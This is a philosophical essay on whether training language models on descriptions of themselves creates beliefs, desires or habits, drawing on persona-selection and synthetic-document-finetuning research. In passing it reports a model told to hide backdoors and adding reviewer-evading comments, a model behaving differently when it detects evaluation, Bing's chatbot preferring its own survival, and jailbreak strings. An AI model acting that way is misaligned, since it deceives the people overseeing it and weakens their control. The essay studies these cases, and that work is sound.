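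The formula still contains the earlier prediction, but now multiplies it by something else. Philosophers have disagreed about how much this matters. In 2022, Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a language model is in effect being asked how a fragment of text might continue, and that this remains true after fine-tuning with human feedback. Grzankowski and colleagues think that later training changes what the model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers improved it as a toy, adding colors and molds. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose. On this view, language models are like Play-Doh, since developers further optimize them for answering questions and giving advice. Shanahan has since moved somewhat toward this position, and now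 says he should have written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it.

A Humean can respond to this in two ways. The first is to say that reinforcement learning adds new desires, such as a desire to be helpful. This would be consistent with Hume's theory, but prediction would no longer be the assistant's only motive, and we would have to ask which desire was at work each time it enacted a description. The second is to say that the assistant still only predicts, but now predicts what a highly rated assistant would write. This explanation is simple but nearly empty, because any disposition can be described as predicting what something with that disposition would write, and Nagel's objection then applies fully.

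An experiment could test whether an assistant writes what it expects itself to write. Researchers could train the assistant on documents that describe it as a bad speller, ask it to forecast how a copy of itself would reply to some question, and then ask it the question directly. If the forecast contained misspellings and the reply didn't, the assistant would be doing something other than writing what it expected. In a base model the forecast and the reply can hardly differ, because forecasting the next line and writing it are the same operation.

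## The view that the desires belong to a simulated character

A model that continues a line beginning "Pangolin:" is writing dialogue for a character. On the fourth reading, the missing desire belongs to that character instead of the model. When a novelist writes about a thief who wants a watch, the desire is the thief's, and the novelist may not care about watches. Similarly, the Humean theory could be true of Pangolin even if the language model wants nothing.

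Several writers have developed this view of language models, and the most recent apply it to training on descriptions. Connecting it to the dispute about Hume goes beyond what they argue.

### Working out who is writing

People who wrote a model's training text disagree about many things, so a good predictor has to infer what kind of author wrote each passage. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where the two contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single author, without any information about who wrote them.

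Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time.

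The network as a whole had no consistent opinion about its small world. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have beliefs of its own, because the beliefs belong to the authors it represents. Andreas also claims that real language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text as an author's own state of mind would. Some evidence comes from a 2017 experiment on a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

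### From simulators to the Assistant

An influential essay on the forum LessWrong, also from 2022, compares a language model to the laws of physics. Physics governs everything a student does, but when the student fails an exam, we conclude that the student, not physics, hasn't mastered the course. The essay calls the model a "simulator" and the characters in its text "simulacra". Given different prompts, the same simulator can produce characters with opposite goals. On this analogy, we don't need to suppose that the model wants to predict text, just as we don't suppose that physics wants planets to stay in orbit.

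In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this idea for chatbots. A chatbot's hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant would. They compare the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on one character in advance, and they illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A player can ask ChatGPT to think of an object, question it, then give up and ask for the answer. If the player regenerates that last reply, ChatGPT will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, so it had not settled on one object beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, but they limit their account to base models and say it is unclear how well it applies after fine-tuning.

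Others extended the account to finished assistants. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2023 passage quoted in the RLHF Book, suggested that if developers punish a simulator for portraying bad characters, it ends up portraying only the helpful Assistant. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had specified this character in very little detail. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist added that most of the Assistant's noticeable traits come either from choices people made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or from models filling in what nobody had specified. If so, documents about AI systems could have a large effect on the character, because they supply details the developers left out.

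Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model, and they don't claim that its ideas are new. In this model, pretraining teaches a language model a wide range of personas, which gives it many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like. Post-training then works like evidence, so when developers train the model to give a certain reply, hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that reply gain weight and the others lose it. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure role-play and says this basic picture remains true afterward.

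Marks and colleagues explain the Pangolin result in the same way. The model gets evidence about the Assistant from example conversations and from documents that describe it. It learns facts about the Assistant as it learns facts about anything else, and uses them when it writes the Assistant's lines. This would explain how learning to report a behavior can lead a model to adopt it, since a writer who knows a character can use that knowledge both to describe the character and to write its dialogue.

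### Adding up the personas

Marks and colleagues state their model in words, but it corresponds to a standard formula for a mixture:

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) × P(y | x, k)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. P(k | x) is the weight of persona k given that prompt, and P(y | x, k) is the probability that persona k would give that reply. The sum runs over all the personas.

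Suppose a model has three hypotheses about Pangolin. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Persona | Chance of replying in German | Weight before documents | Weight after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 1% | 90% | 39.1% |
| German-language assistant | 95% | 2% | 43.5% |
| Language tutor | 30% | 8% | 17.4% |

Before training, the chance of a German reply is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.30, or about 5%. The developer then trains the model on documents stating that Pangolin replies in German. Suppose such documents are 50 times as likely to exist if Pangolin is a German-language assistant as if it is an ordinary one, and 5 times as likely if it is a tutor. Multiplying the old weights by 1, 50 and 5 gives 0.90, 1.00 and 0.40, and dividing these by their total of 2.30 gives the new weights. The chance of a German reply rises to about 47%, although each persona is as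 likely to reply in German as it was before.

The same calculation applies to a demonstration. Suppose the developer instead trains the model on one conversation in which Pangolin replies in German, and the model treats it as full evidence. We multiply the old weights by 1%, 95% and 30%. The new weights are about 17%, 37% and 46%, and the chance of a German reply is 49%. The two kinds of training produce German about equally often, but the demonstration gives the tutor more weight, so a model trained on it should correct users' grammar more often than one trained on the documents.

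The formula also applies within a conversation, where each reply is more evidence about who is speaking. In the model trained on documents, a first reply in German raises the chance that the second will be in German to 87%, while a first reply in English lowers it to below 12%. The ordinary assistant would reply in English, so an English reply makes that persona more likely.

Real training is unlikely to follow this arithmetic exactly. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights what a model already predicted. But some experiments with demonstrations fit the idea well. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests made it express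 a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the user's prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

### Whose desire explains the German

Suppose the documents lead a model to portray Pangolin as wanting its users to practice German, and a user asks in English about the weather. Pangolin replies in German because it wants the user to practice and believes that a German reply would provide that practice. This is an ordinary Humean explanation in which both the belief and the desire are Pangolin's, and the language model only has to represent them.

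On the prediction reading, the belief that Pangolin replies in German combines with the model's own desire to write likely text. On the simulated-character view, the model uses the same information to decide what kind of character to portray, and Pangolin itself need not believe that it replies in German. Similarly, if an editor tells a novelist that a character should be greedier, the novelist will write her that way, but the character doesn't become greedy by believing that she is.

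So the case doesn't contradict the Humean principle that reasoning from beliefs can't produce a new desire without an earlier one. Training changed which character the model was portraying, rather than leading Pangolin to reason its way to wanting users to practice German.

However, the sentence "Pangolin replies in German" doesn't mention a desire. Pangolin might want to help learners, be following its maker's orders, or be unable to write anything else. The model has to supply the motive, and if it portrays Pangolin's German as a mere quirk, Humeans can't explain the behavior by the character's desires. Researchers could train one model on documents that give Pangolin a reason for speaking German and another on documents that describe its German as a malfunction, then compare how often each model uses German. If the rates were the same, the character's desires would probably have little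 effect on the behavior.

The character's desire also doesn't explain why the model writes Pangolin's lines at all. Anyone who thinks the model needs a motive for this must again attribute to it a desire to predict text. The LessWrong essay's comparison with physics suggests that it needs no motive. If so, the language model isn't an agent, and the Humean theory doesn't apply to it.

### Whether a represented desire is a desire

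In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there was anyone "at home" who wanted to survive. The internet is full of text by people who fear death, so a model trained on that text will sometimes portray a character who fears death. The same model could portray a character who welcomed being switched off, which suggests that neither wish is the model's own.

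The characters may still have desires. If Andreas is right, the representation of a desire affects what the model writes much as a desire affects what a person does. For a functionalist, playing that role is most of what it takes to be a desire.

A represented desire can produce more than a portrayal of getting what one wants. When the desired act is producing text, portraying the act is the same as doing it. A thief in a novel never takes a real watch, but a novelist who writes out Pangolin's reply in German has written German. Tools extend this to other acts. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "moot" once a model can send email or use a bank account, because the victim of a role-played fraud loses real money.

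Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability is a stronger objection. Andreas suggests that an agent's beliefs are the parts of its state that carry a lot of information about its observations, while its desires are the parts that don't depend on those observations but predict its actions. A base model infers what Pangolin wants from the prompt, so by this standard its characters hardly have desires. An Assistant that keeps the same preferences through thousands of different conversations comes much closer to having them.

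Researchers could measure this by adapting a test that Shanahan and colleagues describe for false statements. If regenerating a model's reply produces many different answers, the model is probably making things up, while the same false answer each time suggests an error stored in its parameters. They could likewise ask Pangolin a hundred times why it speaks German. A hundred different reasons would suggest that the model invents a motive when asked for one.

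### Aims outside the character

Even if the Assistant has desires, the language model might have others of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so. At the other, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have aims.

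One experiment tested a model outside its usual role by having it continue a user's message instead of replying to it. In the message, the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across many pairs of tasks, while the base model it came from typically gave each side about 50%.

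The user is supposed to be writing these words, so the Assistant's preferences appear to influence text that isn't the Assistant's. The model may have acquired those preferences itself. It may instead have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants, or the Assistant's traits may affect every character the model portrays. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is right, but they count it as evidence against the view that a post-trained model is purely a predictor. However, they find that such models mostly behave like base models outside conversations. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with computer code, as if the sentence had come from a programmer's notebook file. An agent with strong aims of its own would probably show them more often.

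A model might also have a simple mechanism that chooses which character to portray. Suppose it can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might portray Alice as lying, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest.

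Training on descriptions could produce the same kind of switch. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then did so when it could tell it was being evaluated. It might have been portraying a programmer who wants to impress evaluators, or switching between a programmer who always uses type hints and one who never does. If it was switching, neither programmer's desires explain why the hints appeared only during evaluations.

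### What reinforcement learning might add

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any character to imitate. Networks that started from random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Long enough training of this kind might give an assistant dispositions that no character in its pretraining data had.

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to mostly reuse existing personas. Developers train assistants to converse as a knowledgeable, decent person would, and a model that can already portray such people can do this largely without developing a new kind of agency. They compare this to evolution, which adapts an existing forelimb for a new purpose more readily than it grows an additional limb. The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. One study found that models struggled to learn ciphers rare in their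 pretraining data, while another found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer post-training could weaken their case, but they did not find the persona selection model less useful during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training.

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues proposed a different outcome, in which reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant instead of replacing it. The Assistant might still think of itself as honest, for example, but count fewer and fewer things as lies. The commenter would still attribute the resulting goals to the Assistant, but thinks that by this stage the distinction between the Assistant and the model is breaking down. If so, the character's desires would be the system's desires, and a Humean would no longer need to distinguish them.

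Some evidence suggests that finished assistants don't match a single coherent character. A reader of *the void* pointed out that assistants deny they would resist being shut down, yet models have sometimes resisted in tests. *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026) reports that recent models change direction abruptly more often than older ones did, with frequent uses of "wait" or "a-ha". The persona selection model allows for some inconsistency, since it gives the Assistant a range of possible personalities, but the wider that range remains, the less we can explain by asking what the Assistant wants.

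### Whether any result would count against the view

Marks and colleagues list several findings that they think complicate this view. Assistants capable of advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was true. Researchers have also found near-gibberish text that gets models to comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to think of a character whom such text would persuade.

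Proponents of this view attribute these cases to the model as author, not to the character. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may want the character to be wrong or may not know the correct temperature. Similarly, a model that can't count letters can't portray an Assistant who counts them correctly. Contradictory training may leave the model with contradictory ideas of the Assistant, and a gibberish string may disrupt the portrayal much as alcohol would impair a novelist's writing. These explanations are plausible, but they make the view harder to test, because we can attribute almost any behavior that doesn't suit the character to a bad portrayal.

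Another commenter raised this problem about the insecure-code experiment. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so if the trained model had stayed harmless, the commenter argued, supporters of the persona view would have called that a success too. One of the authors replied that the vulnerabilities in the training data looked deliberate, and that the question is whether malice becomes more common. The mixture formula supports the second point. If a malicious persona starts with a weight of 0.1% and is 20 times as likely as the others to write such code, its weight rises to about 2%. The model would still be harmless nearly all the time, but it would misbehave far more often than before. The commenter agreed that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

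The view does make some predictions about descriptions. A third commenter imagined training a model on documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. If developers then train the model to like the beach, it should also become more likely to say that it likes football. For Pangolin, researchers could check whether a model trained only on "Pangolin replies in German" also gives temperatures in Celsius when it answers in English. This would be more likely if the model had adopted a German persona than if it had only acquired a habit of writing German.

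## Does training on descriptions create a belief or only a habit?

Premise (1) of the argument against Hume is that training on descriptions adds a belief to the model and nothing else. If the documents about Pangolin only gave the model a habit of writing German in certain settings, it has no new belief that could have motivated its behavior, and the argument gives Humeans no objection to answer.

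A belief about how an assistant behaves is hard to tell apart from a habit of behaving that way. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, loosely define believing a claim as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. That works for most claims, but a model that answers in German as Pangolin is behaving consistently with "Pangolin replies in German", so the behavior would count as evidence for the belief that is meant to explain it. We therefore need evidence of the belief from other behavior. For example, a model that believes the description should recommend Pangolin to someone learning German and guess that it has more users in Vienna than in Lyon.

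### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for beliefs inside the network. We can find out what people think by offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money anyway. Researchers can, however, inspect all of its internal activity and train a probe to pick out statements that the model represents as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a representation:

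- Accuracy: it should mostly mark true statements as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should treat statements with the same meaning alike, treat a statement and its negation as opposites, and work for combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: it should affect what the model writes.

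All four criteria are matters of degree, and meeting one of them isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein retested earlier probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected a feature that matches truth only in sentences without a negation.

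Accuracy is an awkward standard for implanted claims, which are often false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, since a developer who controls the training data could trick a model into terrible beliefs. They preferred accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why models perform well. Here, accuracy is best used to check the probe, which should be right about ordinary facts before we trust it about Pangolin.

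We would also expect a belief to survive some challenge and still respond to evidence. A model that drops a claim at the first objection never held it very firmly, but a claim that no evidence can shift looks more like a fixation than a belief.

A skeptic could still deny that a model meeting all these standards believes anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concedes this about its own results, which concern only whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. This weaker notion of belief is probably enough for the argument against Hume, since Michael Smith also defines belief by what it tends to do.

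### Training a model on a fictional world

Wang and colleagues developed a widely used procedure for implanting claims:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and summarize it as a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, have a language model think of kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and come up with ideas for each kind.
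3. Have the model write several documents for each idea, then criticize and revise them.
4. Train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were pretraining text.

Revision helped only modestly when the model writing the first drafts had the description of the fictional world. The researchers first thought revision made a large difference, but they later discovered that the model hadn't received the description.

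Researchers used the procedure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, and several others. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law.

Another of their experiments has the structure that Hume's theory describes. The researchers instructed a model to hide backdoors (deliberate security holes) in users' code. They also trained it on documents stating that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments, even though it almost always recognized the claim as false when asked to compare it with the truth. The claim gives a reason to add a comment only if one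 has something to hide, and that goal came from the prompt. The Pangolin experiments had no such instruction, so it is less clear what goal the German replies served.

### How deeply models hold implanted claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model from Meta:

- Prompting: they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (hidden instructions at the start of a conversation) for each claim and used the most effective one.
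- Mechanistic editing: they used a method called AlphaEdit, which directly changes the parameters that link a subject to a fact about it.
- Synthetic document finetuning: they trained the model on 40,000 documents made with a version of Wang and colleagues' procedure, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Their first tests measured whether a model used the claim in related tasks. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Prompted models and models trained on documents used most of the implanted claims in tasks like these, but edited models mostly didn't.

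The differences between prompting and training on documents appeared when the models were challenged. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

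More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. This robustness is some evidence of belief, but the result also suggests that the model wasn't responding much to reasons. The researchers suggest that developers may not have trained models to question their beliefs.

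Finally, Slocum and colleagues used probes. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims implanted by prompting, which models readily abandoned, so passing this test doesn't show much. The researchers then set a harder test using Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained probes specifically to tell false claims from true ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The outcome depended on how plausible the claim was:

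| Kind of false claim | Example | Held up under challenge | Probe could tell it from a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
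| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. One of these probes relied partly on features that respond to how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do. The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so a model may represent some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals.

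The Pangolin description should be an easy case by these standards. Pangolin is fictitious, so nothing the model learned in pretraining contradicts the description. The same is true of a false report about an event after the model's training data ends. "I answer in German" could be harder to implant in an assistant that already knows a lot about how it behaves. The examples in the table are about the outside world, and Slocum and colleagues caution that they tested isolated facts, not values or large systems of belief.

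They also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on many kinds of document, but were much worse at applying the claim to related subjects. This may partly explain why Berglund and colleagues' small models could state what Pangolin does but seldom did it themselves. Google DeepMind has also found this gap between knowing traits and showing them.

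Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in their models by training them only on English documents, but the models gave answers that fit those claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A habit tied to particular English words wouldn't carry over like that. This also counts against the suggestion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's beliefs are only about correlations between tokens.

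### Learning from documents and learning from the prompt

Models use facts in the prompt more flexibly than the same facts learned in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, an earlier Google model, on descriptions of invented celebrities in which the name always came first. The model then had to name the celebrity from a description. It answered almost perfectly when the descriptions were in the prompt, but got almost none right after being trained on them. Training worked somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training worked better than prompting for learning the grammar of artificial languages, at least when the test used the same grammar as the training, so prompting may have an advantage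 only in reasoning about facts.

A person who believes that Pangolin is the chatbot that replies in German can usually say which chatbot replies in German. A model trained only on sentences that begin with Pangolin's name might not be able to. At least one of Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases put the description before the name, which may be one way paraphrasing helped.

Implanting a claim also affects a model's related beliefs unevenly. The forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that in a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated ones changed too. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones didn't always change much.

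Models treat a claim in the prompt like a supposition, reasoning with it freely but soon dropping it when challenged. They hold a claim learned from training documents more firmly, but connect it less well to everything else they have learned. Firmness matters more for the argument against Hume, because supposing something for the sake of argument isn't believing it.

### Whether models weigh their sources

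If training on documents produces beliefs, we would expect models to learn more from trustworthy documents. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found a small effect of this kind. The researchers gave historical figures random codenames and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking codenames to people, along with questions and answers about the codenames. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while statements with the other tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new codenames, each with one of the two tags, but without questions or answers. The model answered questions about the new codenames better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. But when asked directly who a codename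 stood for, it did even better if the statement had carried a tag it had never seen in the first stage of training, a result the researchers couldn't explain.

Berglund and colleagues found a larger effect. They trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the model also saw unsourced descriptions that agreed with one publication or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. When the unsourced descriptions had agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version 92% of the time. When they had always agreed with TechNews, it gave that version 98% of the time. The researchers also asked the model to act as the chatbots, but the early results were inconclusive.

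Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that the apparent credibility of documents hardly mattered. It made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Even when every document began with a warning that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false, only the most implausible claims had a weaker effect. The models easily spotted the warning when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

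These results are compatible if models learn from a source's track record rather than its reputation. In the two earlier studies, a tag or publication helped the model predict other training text. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, distrusting the documents wouldn't have helped the model predict anything. This fits equally well with the view that the model cares only about predicting text and the simpler view that training strengthens whatever reduces prediction error. On either view, the resulting states respond to evidence less well than beliefs should, since a note stating that a document is fabricated is about the best reason a reader could have not to believe it.

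Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that did prevent belief. They trained models on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the models no longer acted as if they believed the claim. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, which left its usual truthful character unchanged. If so, what a model comes to believe from its training depends partly on which character it is playing at the time.

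### Preoccupation with the training topic

Training can also leave a model with a bias toward the training topic, which looks more like having a song stuck in one's head than like holding a belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with narrow training, including 20 trained on synthetic documents about false facts. The researchers compared each model's internal activity on the first five tokens of ordinary web pages before and after training. The difference pointed to the training topic even though the pages were unrelated to it. When they amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about cakes and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about how to bake a cake.

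Someone can believe that cakes bake at 450°F without thinking about cakes when reading the news. The researchers suspect the models overfitted, meaning they adapted too closely to texts on a single topic. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their training documents and better at predicting other text. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly prevented the problem, though the model then sometimes learned the intended material less well.

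Slocum and colleagues found the same preoccupation in what their models wrote. Without precautions, a model trained on false claims about a drug for the disease ALS brought up the drug in answers about careers in health policy. When the researchers asked models what false information they had recently learned, some named the implanted claim. But models named it about as often when asked for recently learned true information, so these answers reflected the preoccupation rather than doubt about the claim. Mixing web pages into the training data and putting a special marker before each document greatly reduced the preoccupation without much weakening belief in the claim, so the two are probably different things.

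### Whether training adds only a constant push

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* offers the most direct alternative to the belief explanation. It found that finetuning often amounts to adding one fixed vector to a network's activity. In three of the four tasks it studied, training pushed the network's activity in almost the same direction whether the text was a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. If training on descriptions did the same, it might make the model generally more likely to use German without giving it any belief about Pangolin.

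But none of the four tasks used descriptions of behavior. Models learned from examples of choices to take risks, or to take them only when a trigger was present. They learned the identity of an unnamed city from its distances to other cities, and that of a mathematical function from its inputs and outputs. The paper mentions the Pangolin experiment only as earlier work.

A constant push would also explain Berglund and colleagues' results poorly. They trained a single model on descriptions of all seven chatbots. A constant push toward one behavior would help with only one of the seven tasks, so it could raise the average score to about 14% at most, but the largest model averaged 37% with paraphrases and extra demonstrations. This isn't conclusive, because in the trigger task, a vector added whether or not the trigger was present still made the model take risks only when it was present, at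 least on prompts like those in training.

For the cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only where the codename appeared. A similar vector, added at Pangolin's name and pushing toward German, might explain the German replies. But a vector that links Pangolin to German, and that the network can use to answer various questions, is close to a stored fact about Pangolin. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims using adapters, small sets of added parameters, that could change the output of each modified part of the network along only one direction. This took ten passes through the documents instead of one. A very simple change can therefore create a belief, so simplicity alone doesn't show that training added only a habit.

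Recent experiments suggest that a model can learn information from documents without showing a visible habit. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two open models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Afterward the models almost never showed either trait. The researchers then trained them on examples of one trait, such as explaining science like a rubber duck, and the other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to relevant questions. That other trait didn't appear in models that hadn't seen the documents. When the examples instead showed a similar trait that the documents hadn't mentioned, it appeared at most 10% of the time.

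A model that had only learned a habit of discouraging friendships should have shown it immediately. However, Hahm and colleagues found another pattern that looks more like association than belief. They added documents in which a character other than Ducky discourages friendships and recommends whisky. A model later trained only to explain science like a duck recommended whisky in 64% of responses to relevant questions, although the documents don't imply that Ducky recommends it.

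### What follows for the four readings

If training on descriptions left only a habit, all four readings would fail, because each requires the model to have information about what Pangolin or the model itself does. Premise (1) would be false, and the German replies would not be evidence about whether beliefs can motivate. The results on false facts make it unlikely that training leaves only a habit when the claims are plausible and the documents are varied. That remains a serious possibility for the 2023 experiments, which used only paraphrases.

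If training left an ordinary belief, that would fit both the prediction reading and the persona reading. The prediction reading requires a belief that can combine with the desire to predict text, and the persona reading requires information about the character. Only versions of the intention reading that treat an intention as a special kind of belief would survive. The besire reading would be harder to defend if a model represented "I answer in German" the same way as a claim about a golfer, since the claim about the golfer doesn't direct the model to do anything. But Slocum and colleagues' probes measured only whether the model represented a claim as true, so they could have missed a part of the state that directs behavior.

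A model might also act on a description in most settings but reject it on reflection, as Haiku did with the law of gravity. This would count against the intention reading, because someone who intends to answer in German doesn't normally think it over and then deny that she will. The persona reading could explain it if the model portrays a different character when asked to reflect.

Finally, training might leave both a belief and a preoccupation with German. Premise (1) would then be false because training added more than a belief, and the preoccupation could have produced the German answers. An experimenter could check by training one model on the Pangolin documents alone and another on the same documents mixed with ordinary web pages. If both models believed the description equally firmly but only the first, preoccupied model answered in German, the belief wouldn't be the cause.

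## Does the model have to take the description to be about itself?

A model could firmly believe that Pangolin replies in German and still regard Pangolin as some other system. People seldom act on what they know about a stranger's habits. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. If the story says that Pitt must take a daily medication for a severe illness, he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be this Brad Pitt. He lacks self-locating knowledge. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, which we express with words such as "I" or "now".

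If models are like the amnesiac, a description can't change a model's behavior until the model takes it to be about itself. The belief that motivates the model would then be "I reply in German", not "Pangolin replies in German".

### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each lap. Finally he realized that he was that shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

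John Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped when he came to believe "I am making a mess", and he argues that the explanation fails if we replace the "I". "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we assume he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". Even a belief about the right person might not have made him stop. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the counter, he might have seen his reflection without recognizing himself, thought "he is making a mess" and walked faster.

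"I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry concludes that we have to distinguish what someone believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, though each believes something about a different person. Because they share that state, we expect them all to look in their carts.

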